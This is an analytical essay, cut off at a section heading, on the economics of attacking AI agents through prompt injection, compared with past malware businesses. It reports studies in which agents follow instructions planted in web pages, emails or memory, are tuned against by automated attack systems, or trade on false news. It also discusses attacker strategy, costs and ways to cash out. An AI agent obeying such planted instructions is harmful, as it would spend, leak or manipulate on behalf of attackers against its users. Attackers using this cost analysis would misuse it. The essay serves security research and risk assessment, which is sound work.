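Agents may be cheaper to reach because they can read far more pages than people do. With the search results of 2007, a person who clicked on one of ten links at random would have reached a malicious page in about 0.13% of searches. An agent that opened all ten would have reached one in about 1.3% of searches. Agents may also read more of each page. A person might never scroll down to the fortieth review of a kettle, but an agent asked to summarise the reviews could read every one.

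This extra reading lowers the cost per exposure only if the attacker doesn't pay for each exposure. If agents open a compromised page ten times as often as people would, the attacker gets ten times as many exposures at no extra cost. An attacker who buys ads by the impression would have to pay for all of them. Heavy reading therefore favours attacks through search results, comments and compromised websites much more than attacks through advertising.

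A few search and model companies choose what agents read, and they could remove a malicious page from the view of millions of agents at once. This could make agents harder to reach. But advertising was also concentrated, and its large companies could not protect visitors from malware in ads they had never inspected. Zarras and colleagues cite research that found DoubleClick on 80% of the websites that carried ads. In the study by Provos and colleagues, one major ad network appeared in 60% of the chains that delivered malware through ads.

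The argument is stronger for search than for advertising because a search company reads a page before listing it. But a page can change after the search engine has read it, and a new comment can appear on a page with an excellent reputation. Even when Google was scanning about a billion pages a day for signs of malware, 1.3% of its searches returned a malicious result.

Concentration also affects how long an attack lasts. Provos and colleagues saw malicious ads appear on thousands of websites almost at once and vanish just as quickly after detection, because a central company controlled the ads. Infections on individual websites lasted longer because each owner had to clean up separately. Similarly, an attack that gets past a large search or model company could reach many agents before the company stops it. Instructions scattered across small websites would reach fewer agents at a time but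 take longer to remove.

Search companies don't control what arrives in a user's inbox or calendar. The mail provider can filter it, but once a message gets through, an agent with access to the account may read it during an unrelated task. Each message costs little to send, and attackers don't have to compete for a search ranking. The early market reflects these advantages. Of the four kinds of attack generator that Proofpoint lists, three produce emails, PDFs and calendar invitations, and one produces web pages.

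## What did attackers earn from an infected computer, and what could a hijacked agent earn them?

Criminals had several ways to make money from an infected computer, and the surviving records suggest that most machines brought in a few dollars or less. A hijacked agent offers some of the same ways to make money and a few new ones. Its value is harder to estimate because the evidence comes from experiments, not criminals' records.

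### How criminals used infected computers

Grier and colleagues sorted the malware in their 2012 study by how it made money and estimated each type's importance from address lookups for the exploit pages that delivered it. About 51% of these lookups were for pages that delivered droppers, whose owners sell access to infected computers by installing other people's malware for a fee. Information stealers, which collect passwords and bank logins, accounted for 21%, and fake antivirus programs for 14%. Browser hijackers, which send people's searches to websites that pay for visitors, accounted for another 8%. The leading malware families included no spam programs, though sending spam is a well-known use of infected computers.

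These shares measure visits to exploit pages, not infections or income. The sample was also small, with an estimated 47,250 lookups in 60 days.

One dropper, ZeroAccess, accounted for 35% of the lookups. Grier and colleagues classified it as a dropper because it could install other malware. But according to *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014), ZeroAccess's owners made most of their money from click fraud, which means faking ad clicks that advertisers pay for. Counting ZeroAccess as click fraud would make click fraud the largest category and reduce droppers to 16%.

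The owners of ZeroAccess also changed how they made money more than once. In 2010 the malware mainly spread fake antivirus software. A new version in May 2011 mined Bitcoin and clicked on adverts instead, and in 2012 a further version began to hijack people's searches. Each infected computer ran a basic program that did nothing harmful by itself but could receive new modules. The owners could therefore switch to whatever paid best without infecting the same computers again, which an attacker who controls an agent for only one task can't do.

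### Fake antivirus software

A fake antivirus program shows invented warnings and offers to remove the threats if the computer's owner buys a licence. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011) uses unusually good evidence of what three such businesses earned. The researchers traced network traffic from infected machines to the firms' servers and took their evidence to the hosting companies, which shut the servers down and gave the researchers access to the contents, including databases of installations, sales, refunds and payments to affiliates.

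| | First firm | Second firm | Third firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period of the records | About 3 months | 16 months | About 30 months |
| Installations | 8.4 million | 6.6 million | 91.3 million |
| Licences sold | 189,000 | 137,000 | 1.97 million |
| Installations that led to a sale | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Income | $11.3 million | $5.0 million | $116.9 million |
| Income per installation | $1.35 | $0.76 | $1.28 |

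About 98% of installations never led to a sale, but across the three firms the average installation still brought in $1.25, seven to twelve times the 10 to 18 cents that criminals charged for an American or British install in 2011. Of the people who paid, 77% lived in the United States, perhaps because the programs were mainly in English, so an American installation was probably worth more than the average.

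The firms paid affiliates 30–80% of the sales they generated, or $0.38 to $1.00 of the average $1.25. At those rates, an affiliate could have bought installs from another criminal and still made a profit. The third firm's most successful affiliate earned $3.86 million. However, not all of the installations came from drive-by downloads.

The figures for the second and third firms may be too low. They work out at $37 and $59 per licence, but the firms' cheapest licences cost $49.95 and $79.90 (the third firm's price includes a compulsory support fee). Stone-Gross and colleagues don't explain the difference.

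Victims paid by credit card, so they could ask the firm for a refund or ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. A firm with too many chargebacks could lose its ability to accept cards, so all three firms gave refunds to customers who complained. On days when the first firm had 100 more chargebacks, it gave about 64 more refunds, after allowing for recent sales. Refunds and chargebacks totaled $14.6 million, or 11% of the three firms' income. Fewer than one buyer in ten asked for a refund.

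The payment company sent the rest of the money to bank accounts in the names of shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. The firms then paid their affiliates through WebMoney, an electronic currency whose transfers were anonymous and irreversible. A victim's chargeback could therefore hurt the firm but couldn't reverse the firm's earlier payment to the affiliate.

### Click fraud

Click fraud took money from advertisers, and the computer's owner often noticed nothing. ZeroAccess had two modules for it. One opened web pages in a hidden window and clicked on the adverts. The other waited until the owner searched for something and clicked on a result, then sent the browser to an advertiser's site instead. The second method delivered a real person who might buy something, which mattered because ad networks paid less for visitors who never did.

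Pearce and colleagues estimated the income using data from one of the largest ad networks. In December 2013, Microsoft tried to shut down the part of ZeroAccess that ran the click fraud. The researchers looked for sellers of ad traffic whose clicks changed both when Microsoft acted and when the owners responded, and identified 54 whose traffic came mostly from ZeroAccess. Extrapolating from these sellers, they estimated that ZeroAccess produced about a million false clicks a day, which cost advertisers roughly $100,000 a day. They stress that the estimate is coarse because no single company can see all the payments.

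Advertisers also lost more than the criminals received. The search engine typically kept 30% of the price of a click, and other middlemen could take a share of the rest, so the owners of ZeroAccess made at most about $70,000 a day. The security company Symantec estimated in August 2013 that ZeroAccess had infected 1.9 million computers, so each computer earned the owners at most 3.7 cents a day on average. At that rate, a computer would earn back an install price of 10 to 18 cents in three to five days and bring in about $1.10 in a month.

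Click fraud was therefore profitable only if the criminals kept control of the computer. If the owner cleaned it after one day, they lost money on it. Cashing out was comparatively easy because the income arrived as payment for advertising, mixed with money from real clicks. Pearce and colleagues note that this also laundered the money.

### One ransomware campaign, from visits to payments

Attackers use ransomware to encrypt a victim's files, then demand payment for restoring them. In 2015 the security company Cisco estimated what one group earned by spreading ransomware with Angler, one of the largest exploit kits of the time. Security Affairs, a news site, published the full calculation, which starts with one server's traffic for one day. Each server lasted about a day, and the group used 147 of them in July.

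| Step | One server for a day | 147 servers in July 2015 | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visitors | 90,000 | 13.2 million | Cisco's data on the campaign |
| Visitors who received an exploit | 9,000 | 1.3 million | Cisco's data on the campaign |
| Infected computers (40%) | 3,600 | 529,000 | Earlier Cisco research |
| Infections with ransomware (62%) | 2,232 | 328,000 | Earlier research |
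| Victims who paid (2.9%) | 65 | 9,500 | A study by Symantec |
| Income at $300 per victim | $19,400 | $2.85 million | Average ransom demand |

Cisco multiplied the monthly income by twelve to get about $34 million a year. One of its researchers told SC Media that the company had rounded this down to $30 million. Cisco Talos, the company's research team, then doubled the $30 million to get $60 million for Angler as a whole, because this group of attackers accounted for up to half of the kit's activity.

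Only the top two rows and the number of servers come from the campaign itself. As SecurityWeek reported, Cisco took the infection rate, the share of infections that delivered ransomware and the share of victims who paid from other research, and nobody counted the ransoms. The payment rate matters most because it is the hardest to check and the total changes in proportion to it. If 0.5% of victims had paid instead of 2.9%, the group would have earned about $490,000 that month.

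The number of visitors is also uncertain. Cisco Talos and SC Media describe the group as targeting 90,000 people a day, but the calculation works only if that was the number for each server. If it was the total for all servers, the annual income falls to about $7 million. SecurityWeek reports 9,000 exploits a day from each server, which agrees with the calculation. The calculation also assumes that all 147 servers were equally busy.

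If the estimate is right, the group earned $8.70 per ransomware infection, $5.40 per infected computer and 22 cents per visitor. At the 2011 American price, 529,000 infections would have cost $53,000 to $95,000, or 2–3% of the group's supposed income. Prices may have risen by 2015, but such a wide margin is another reason to suspect that the estimate is too high.

Ransomware nevertheless had an advantage over fake antivirus software. Gangs usually demanded Bitcoin, so there was no card company to refund the victim. They also needed control of the computer only long enough to encrypt the files, which makes ransomware a better model than click fraud for an agent hijack that lasts only one task.

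### Unwanted software and planted recommendations

The makers of unwanted software made money from other people's computers without breaking into them. The installers that carried their programs asked for consent, but according to *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, a single click could accept eight programs, and people often did not know what they did. Some of the programs required a subscription to repair harmless settings.

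Developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation, depending on the country. The top price was about eight times what criminals had paid for an American install in 2011. Developers presumably expected to earn more from each user than they paid, although the researchers had no access to their accounts. One of the largest companies that arranged these installations reported $460 million in revenue for 2014, more than ten times what Cisco estimated the Angler group made in a year.

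Google's Safe Browsing service gave over 60 million warnings a week about downloads from these networks, nearly three times as many as for malware. These warnings were for attempted downloads, many of which probably failed. But a separate Google cleaning tool indicated that tens of millions of computers had unwanted software.

Nominal consent made the business easier to run. The companies could raise venture capital, advertise for affiliates and take payments openly. They hid some of their activity. The installers checked for antivirus software and chose programs it wouldn't detect, and one setting could delay a program's activity for 20 days. But the companies were under much less pressure to hide than malware sellers were. The researchers monitored four networks for a year and had to update their monitoring programs at most once per network.

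Microsoft reported in 2026 that companies were planting instructions in the memories of AI assistants so that the assistants would recommend those companies. Like a changed search engine in a browser, a planted memory can influence a person's choices for months without further work by the company.

A recommendation planted in an assistant's memory earns money through ordinary sales. The seller doesn't have to launder the income, and a customer who receives a real product may never ask for a refund or find out why the assistant suggested it. The memory's value depends on how many purchases it changes. If it leads to one extra sale of $100 and the seller's profit margin is 10%, the seller could pay up to $10 for it. If only one in every hundred planted memories leads to such a sale, each is worth 10 cents, the bottom of the price range for unwanted software. These sales figures are invented,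 but they illustrate how a weak influence could be profitable if planting it costs almost nothing.

Companies with a reputation to protect also have more to lose than criminals, so they may stop if customers or regulators object. But the history of unwanted software suggests that many will continue as long as they can claim the user agreed.

### How a hijacked agent could make money

The average income from a hijack is

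share of hijacks that produce a payment × average payment × share the attacker keeps.

About 2.2% of fake antivirus installations led to a sale, and each sale brought in about $58, which gives the $1.25 per installation before refunds and commissions. An attacker could make money from a hijacked agent in at least six ways, which differ mainly in how the attacker collects the money and whether the victim can recover it.

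| Source of income | How the attacker gets the money | What the victim can undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | A transfer, or a purchase from a shop the attacker controls | Many card payments, but rarely a cryptocurrency transfer |
| Stolen logins | Emptying the account or selling the login | The victim can change the password, but may not recover earlier losses |
| Private data | Blackmail or sale | Nothing, once the attacker has a copy |
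| Paid model access | Using or reselling the victim's subscription | The provider can cancel access and may waive the bill |
| Biased recommendations | Ordinary sales or commissions | The purchase, if the victim notices and the shop accepts returns |
| Forced trades | Trading ahead of the agents | Very little, since there is no equivalent of a chargeback |

#### Payments

Making a hijacked agent pay is the attacker's most direct way to earn money, but taking card payments is risky. People who bought fake antivirus software entered their own card details and received a licence key that stopped the warnings. Someone who discovers a purchase they never requested has a much stronger reason to complain. A shop that relied on purchases by hijacked agents would probably reach its chargeback limit sooner than the fake antivirus firms did.

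A fraudulent seller might still have time to disappear with the money before chargebacks arrive. Payment companies typically paid the fake antivirus firms every two weeks or every month, while chargebacks took 11 to 24 days longer than refunds on average. If a seller had closed by the time the chargebacks arrived, the payment company bore the loss. That gives payment companies a reason to investigate new sellers and delay paying them.

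Many attempts will also fail before any money moves. Google's agent, for example, may ask the user to complete a payment. If one hijack in twenty produces a $50 purchase and the attacker keeps half after reversals and fees, the average hijack earns $1.25, the same as a fake antivirus installation. An attacker would keep more of each payment by making the agent send cryptocurrency, but would need victims whose agents have access to it.

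#### Logins and private data

Criminals who infected thousands of computers had no time to examine each one. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason ransomware attackers treat all victims alike. Almost everyone has files they want back, so an attacker can make the same threat to every victim. But some victims have backups, and many would pay more to keep a secret than to recover their files. A language model could search each victim's data for whatever is most valuable.

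Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and about 30% of its results were wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% wrong. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The extra cost was worthwhile if an attacker could sell a password for more than 40 cents or a card number for more than $4.48. People emailed passwords more often in Enron's time, so a modern mailbox would probably contain fewer.

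The model costs 40 to 67 cents per employee. In 2011, a criminal could buy access to several American computers for that much, so reading the victim's email would have cost more than the break-in. More personal secrets cost more to find. Carlini and colleagues gave a stronger model each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It used clues spread over many messages to correctly identify one man who was having an affair with a colleague. Processing all 150 employees' emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total were $3,000, the search would have cost $20 per employee and found one affair.

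These were 2025 prices, and models have been getting cheaper. One small model in the study was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. If the cost of finding personal secrets fell as much, the search would cost 20 cents per person.

A hijacked agent could make the search even cheaper for the attacker, because it already contains a language model and may have access to the mailbox. The attacker could instruct it to find the passwords and send only those, and the victim would pay for the search. But the agent might refuse, and the attacker may have only one task in which to try. If the agent forwards the messages instead, the attacker can search them later with any model, but has to pay for the search.

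Language models could also change which countries are worth attacking. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, conventional tools found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth of what they found in English. The language model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. Installs in some regions were very cheap in 2011, partly because criminals had few ways to make money there. Attackers who can search data in any language may find victims in those regions more valuable, although the victims will still have less money to steal.

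Not every search is profitable. Another experiment checked a million public images from the web for financial documents, at about one cent per image, and found 12 with sensitive information, or one for about every $830 spent. Sensitive information is much more common in private collections. From 540 photos on one researcher's phone, models extracted relatives' names, birth dates and addresses, along with medical details from an invoice.

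Attackers can use stolen logins themselves or sell them. Blackmail takes more work, because the attacker has to contact the victim, make a credible threat and collect the money. The threat also reveals the theft. Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can find a secret, but they did not test how many people would pay to protect one. If 2.9% paid, as Cisco assumed for ransomware, a $300 demand would bring in $8.70 on average per victim with a usable secret. In the Enron test, the model reported one such secret among 150 people, so the average would be about 6 cents per mailbox. Blackmail by this method would need much larger demands, more secrets per mailbox or better ways to choose victims.

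#### Model access and biased recommendations

ZeroAccess used its victims' computers to mine Bitcoin, and a hijacked agent could likewise work for the attacker at its owner's expense. This saves the attacker at most the normal price of the work. Since $60 to $100 pays for a cheap model to read half a million emails, a few minutes of a stolen session are worth very little. Login details that give weeks of access to an expensive model would be worth more, because the attacker could sell them. The provider can cancel them once it notices unusual use, so buyers would pay less if that was likely to happen soon.

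Criminals, as well as companies promoting their own products, can profit from biased recommendations. Many shops pay a commission to anyone who sends them a customer, and an attacker could make an agent buy through the attacker's link. The user would receive the product they wanted at the usual price and have no reason to complain. ZeroAccess diverted people to advertisers, but those people might not buy anything. An agent shopping for its user is already there to buy, so each visit is worth more to the shop. The attacker would earn a few per cent of the price, and the shop might refuse to pay if it noticed that one partner's customers were all agents.

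#### Forced trades

Some agents can trade shares. The American broker Robinhood lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and other brokers offer similar services. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how such an agent responds to a false news report, such as one claiming that a company's chief executive has been arrested. The agent often traded as the attacker wanted. It was still following its owner's instructions, so this is not strictly a hijack, but the attacker chose the evidence it acted on.

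Each agent in the study had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A false report that favoured a share made each agent buy about $16,000 worth. The attacker doesn't receive that money, and can profit only by buying the share before the agents do and selling it to them when their orders raise the price. Wang and Saxena estimate the gain at around $10 per agent, using a rough formula for how much an order moves the price of a thinly traded share. They did not test this estimate, and the gain would be smaller for shares in larger companies.

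The cost, however, hardly depends on the number of victims. Writing the false report with a language model costs less than one cent, posting it is almost free, and every agent that follows the same news source may read it. At $10 per agent, ten agents would bring in only $100, but a thousand would bring in $10,000.

The attacker needs capital and a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena's basic attacker has neither and can only post messages. The account also creates a record of who bought the share shortly before the false report appeared, and spreading false news to move prices already counts as market manipulation. Hackers who only want to sell stolen passwords don't face that problem.

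Victims may be slow to notice the attack, because whether they lose money depends on the market. Wang and Saxena simulated a two-month campaign of false reports that made the agent buy shares in six companies while several of those shares were rising. The victims ended up with an average of $1,309 more than they would have had without the attack, although they took larger risks. A campaign that made the agent sell or stay out of the market cost them an average of $309.

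## How often do attacks on agents succeed, and what does it cost to keep them working?

These income estimates all assume the attacker has already hijacked an agent. To know what a thousand exposures are worth, the attacker also needs to know how often attacks succeed. Published success rates for attacks on AI agents range from zero to more than 90%, in large part because researchers measure different things.

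### Three success rates

Suppose an attacker puts text on a web page telling a shopping agent to buy a gift card and send the attacker the code. The agent may follow the instruction and start looking for gift cards, but the purchase may still fail because the shop rejects the payment or the user declines to confirm it. Even if the attacker gets the code, the shop may cancel the card before anyone spends it.

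This gives three rates, each a share of all exposures:

- The compliance rate counts the cases in which the model follows the planted instruction.
- The completion rate counts the cases in which the agent carries out the harmful action.
- The payment rate counts the cases in which the attacker ends up with money.

In a hypothetical 10,000 exposures to an attack, a model follows the attacker's instruction 200 times, completes the requested purchase 100 times and earns the attacker money five times. The attack's success rate is 2%, 1% or 0.05%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success.

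Blackhole's 9–14% infection rate is closest to a completion rate, because an infected computer was already running the customer's malware. Laboratory tests of agents can measure compliance and completion, but not payment, which depends on banks, shops and victims. The best payment figures still come from older crimes. For example, 2.2% of fake antivirus installations led to a sale.

### Instructions already on the web

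In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested how often models follow instructions planted in real web pages. They randomly chose 100 different instructions from those they had found in a large survey, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

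| Format of the page | Compliance rate | Trials that ended in an error | Compliance rate without the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text, with all code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| The server's full response, including technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Plain text probably did worst because it removes the clues that an instruction doesn't belong. Many of the instructions were in parts of the page that people never see, such as comments in the code. The other formats showed where that text came from, but in plain text it looked like any other sentence.

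Khodayari and colleagues warn that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. But leaving out the errors raises those rates only slightly, so length can't explain most of the difference.

Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8.0% of the planted instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups of models. Proprietary commercial models complied in five of 800 trials across all formats. They also pointed out the planted instruction in a quarter of their trials. However, a model that identifies an instruction may still follow it, as happened in six trials.

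The compliance rate across all 5,200 trials was 1.6%. This is a reasonable estimate of the success rate for an attacker who copies an instruction and never tests it. It may be too high, because many of the instructions asked for something harmless, such as a list of random numbers, and a model might be less likely to follow a request to move money. It may also be too low, because a criminal who wanted money would have a reason to test the text before publishing it.

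### Attacks tuned to a target

Researchers have automated that testing. A language model writes an instruction, a program checks whether the target agent carried it out, and the language model uses the result to write a better one. Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a collection of simulated jobs in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Each scenario combines a user's request with a harmful goal, and software checks whether the agent achieved that goal, so the results measure how often it did.

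*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) trained a small model to write such attacks. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced PIMiner, a system that keeps notes on what worked and consults them before the next attack. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared its own system with PIMiner and two others. The table compares the best tuned attack in each experiment with the best ready-made text, which anyone can copy from published research.

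| Target model | Ready-made text, one try | Best tuned attack | Tries allowed per scenario | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% | 260 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% | 260 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 53% | 10 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 86.7% | 10 | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 3.3% | 10 | Wang and colleagues |
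| Qwen3.6-35B | 10.4% | 84.1% | 41 | Damianakis and Psounis |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 529 | Damianakis and Psounis |

The two rows for GPT-5-nano show that its completion rate on the same benchmark can be about 2%, 11.5% or 53% (from only 30 scenarios), depending on the attacker. A low rate against ready-made attack text is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

The target model matters just as much. PIMiner broke only one of 30 scenarios on Claude Opus 4.5. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the ready-made text broke four of 97 scenarios, and hundreds of further tries added only two. One of the rival systems also broke four scenarios on Haiku 5.5, using text that simply stated what the attacker wanted. Some harmful requests may look reasonable enough in context that they need no disguise, so a well-defended model could still fail occasionally without any tuning of the attack text, and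 tuning could add few further failures.

In these experiments, the attacking system is told what the user asked for and whether each try worked, and it can attack the same scenario again. Somebody who plants text on a web page usually has none of these advantages. Damianakis and Psounis say that their numbers favour the attacker and do not estimate the risk in real use. The first-try rates are more realistic, since a criminal could tune an attack in private and then show it to each victim once. On Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest trained system succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios at the first try, and PIMiner succeeded in 31.9%.

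A tuned attack can also let the agent finish the user's task. Chen and colleagues rewarded their system for attacks that did so. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of users' tasks under attack and 80% without an attack. A user who gets the expected result has less reason to look for an unexpected payment, which may also raise the payment rate.

### Results from developers and competitions

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, their testing reports for new models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test. Opus 5 had already been a large improvement. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security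 company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, if the scenarios are a fair sample and independent of one another. Even a 0.1% success rate would give an attacker 1,000 hijacks per million exposures.

The Gray Swan success rate of 2.0% is a total after 15 tries, but a mass attacker may get only one try at each agent. The rate per try would be 0.13% if every try had the same chance in every scenario, or the full 2.0% if the first try succeeded in every vulnerable scenario. With attacks of similar quality, a criminal could therefore expect between about one and 20 hijacks per thousand exposures.

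An older model shows why the number of tries matters so much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. For independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% within eight tries and almost 100% by 200. The measured rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, so the tries were clearly not independent. Attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. An attacker who can move on to another victim would do better to spread the tries over many agents than to keep attacking one that has refused.

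Google's results are less reassuring than Anthropic's. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which an attacker with 150 tries succeeded in 40% of scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Google limited the attacker to one family of techniques, the attacker succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same techniques but evidently didn't concentrate on them. Automated tests can therefore miss weaknesses that a more focused attacker would find.

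*Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition to find such weaknesses, which Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 competitors had to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, an average of nearly 600 each, and broke every model at least once. Wang and colleagues report that the human competitors' first-try success rate averaged 1.0%, while PIMiner achieved 28.6% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21 scenarios from the same competition.

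### What a tuned attack costs

PIMiner needed about $20 of queries to the target models while building its notes. That figure excludes the Claude subscription that ran the attacking side and the researchers' own work. The researchers have published their code, so a criminal wouldn't have to repeat that work. Wang and colleagues estimate that methods that train a special attack model typically need around 10,000 queries, which cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5. For comparison, the median price of a single browser or software exploit on RuMarket was about $2,000.

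Damianakis and Psounis measured computing time instead. AutoDojo, one of the systems they tested, used 51 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to attack the 389 AgentDojo scenarios it supports. It succeeded in about 240, or one every 13 minutes of GPU time. The version of their own system that needed the least computing time used 29 GPU-hours on nearly all 949 scenarios and succeeded in 230, or one about every eight minutes. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, each success would cost 25 to 42 cents.

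Those figures are for Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Claude Haiku 5.5 is better defended, and the researchers' system needed 44,500 runs of the agent to break two more scenarios than the ready-made text had. If each run cost one cent, each extra scenario would cost more than $220, at least 500 times the cost on Qwen. Model training can thus make tuning an attack unprofitable without reducing the success rate to zero.

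A criminal wouldn't need to break hundreds of scenarios separately. One text that worked against many users' agents would be enough, but it would have to work whatever each user had asked for. The low costs per scenario don't include the cost of finding such a text.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker could reuse either the text of an attack or the knowledge of how to write one. The knowledge seems to transfer well between models. Wang and colleagues built up the notes of PIMiner, an attack system, by attacking four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Using those notes on models it had never attacked, PIMiner succeeded in 53.3% of AgentDojo scenarios on GPT-5.1 and 86.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had ten tries to adapt each attack, so these results don't show that the same text works on different models.

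Other attackers can use PIMiner's notes too. With them, a simpler attack system running on Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 14% to 52%. Criminals could sell notes like these as they once sold exploits, but they would face the same problem, that buyers can copy what they buy.

Chen and colleagues report that many of their finished texts also worked on models and tasks not used in training. But transfer is much weaker when the new target is well defended, so an attacker who can already break weakly defended models still has most of the work left to do. In tests by Damianakis and Psounis, PIMiner succeeded in 57.3% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B but only 5.2% on Claude Haiku 5.5.

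### How long does an attack last?

Kit authors had to keep adding exploits as computer owners installed patches. An attack on agents could lose most of its value much more suddenly, because one update can change the model for everyone.

The best evidence on how many old attacks still work after a defense is added comes from Damianakis and Psounis. They took injections that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B, added one of three systems that restrict what an agent may do, and retried each injection once, unaltered. Only 2.6–8.3% still worked. An attacker who adapted the injections would succeed at least that often.

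Even so, old attacks can remain useful for years. AgentDojo's ready-made attack text dates from 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train their models against it. In an earlier experiment, it succeeded in 30.7% of scenarios on GPT-4o-mini. In 2026 it still succeeded in 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. The earlier experiment used a different set-up, and the models aren't successive versions of one model, so the fall doesn't cleanly measure how much the attack has weakened with age.

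When a defense lowers attackers' success rate, they can regain some of it by tuning a new attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used attacks on Gemini 2.0 to strengthen Gemini 2.5. SecurityWeek reports results for one automated method, which an attacker can use without knowing how the model works. In a test involving email, its success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. The update roughly halved the attacker's return per exposure, but an attacker willing to tune a new attack still succeeded more than half the time. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex", and accepts that no model is completely immune.

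Updates can also create new weaknesses. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted in. Attackers who notice a change like this can switch to the weaker route.

Criminals may not know when to check whether an attack still works, because companies can also change the software around a model. Anthropic tests its browser extension with the model alone, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. Google has specialists who attack its office software, and it catalogues the attacks they find so it can update its defences before criminals use them. An attack could therefore stop working overnight even if the model's name stayed the same. None of these experiments followed a particular attack from day to day, so an attack's typical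 lifetime could be anything from hours to months.

### One model, millions of agents

A long life matters less when one attack can reach many victims at once. The cost of developing an attack, spread over the hijacks it produces, is

cost of the attack ÷ (exposures per day × completion rate × days until it stops working).

The table assumes that a new attack costs $100 and reaches 10,000 agents a day. It leaves out the cost of reaching them.

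| Completion rate | Works for one day | Works for a week | Works for 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $10.00 | $1.43 | $0.33 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $0.14 | $0.03 |
| 10% | $0.10 | $0.01 | less than $0.01 |

At a completion rate of 1%, the attack must last about a week before its development cost per hijack falls to the 10–18 cents that criminals paid for an American install in 2011. If it reached a million agents a day, the cost would fall that far within the first day. When millions of agents share one model, an attacker who can reach enough of them can profit even if the company fixes the problem quickly.

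However, users of the same model are not all equally vulnerable. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 often succeeded in a graphical desktop, but VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. Agents also have different tools and receive different requests, so text that takes over an agent while it sorts email may do nothing while the same agent compares hotels.

An attack that reaches many agents is also more likely to be detected. The company that hosts a model handles the traffic of every agent using it, so it can notice the same strange instruction in thousands of sessions. An attacker may earn more by using an attack sparingly, just as sellers of infected computers did better when they installed few enough programs that the owner didn't notice.

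An attacker can download the same open-weight model that victims use and tune an attack in private, without sending suspicious queries to the company that made it. If the company then releases a safer version, each person or business running the old one has to replace it. Until they do, their agents would be much like the unpatched browsers that exploit kits depended on, and an attack could keep working against them long after it was discovered.

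## How much criminal targeting of agents has been seen so far?

Most of these success rates come from tests. The evidence about real attacks is mainly two surveys of the web, about two dozen examples that security companies have published, and adverts on criminal forums. Criminals have clearly begun writing instructions for AI systems, but none of these companies identifies a victim who lost money.

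### Injections on the public web

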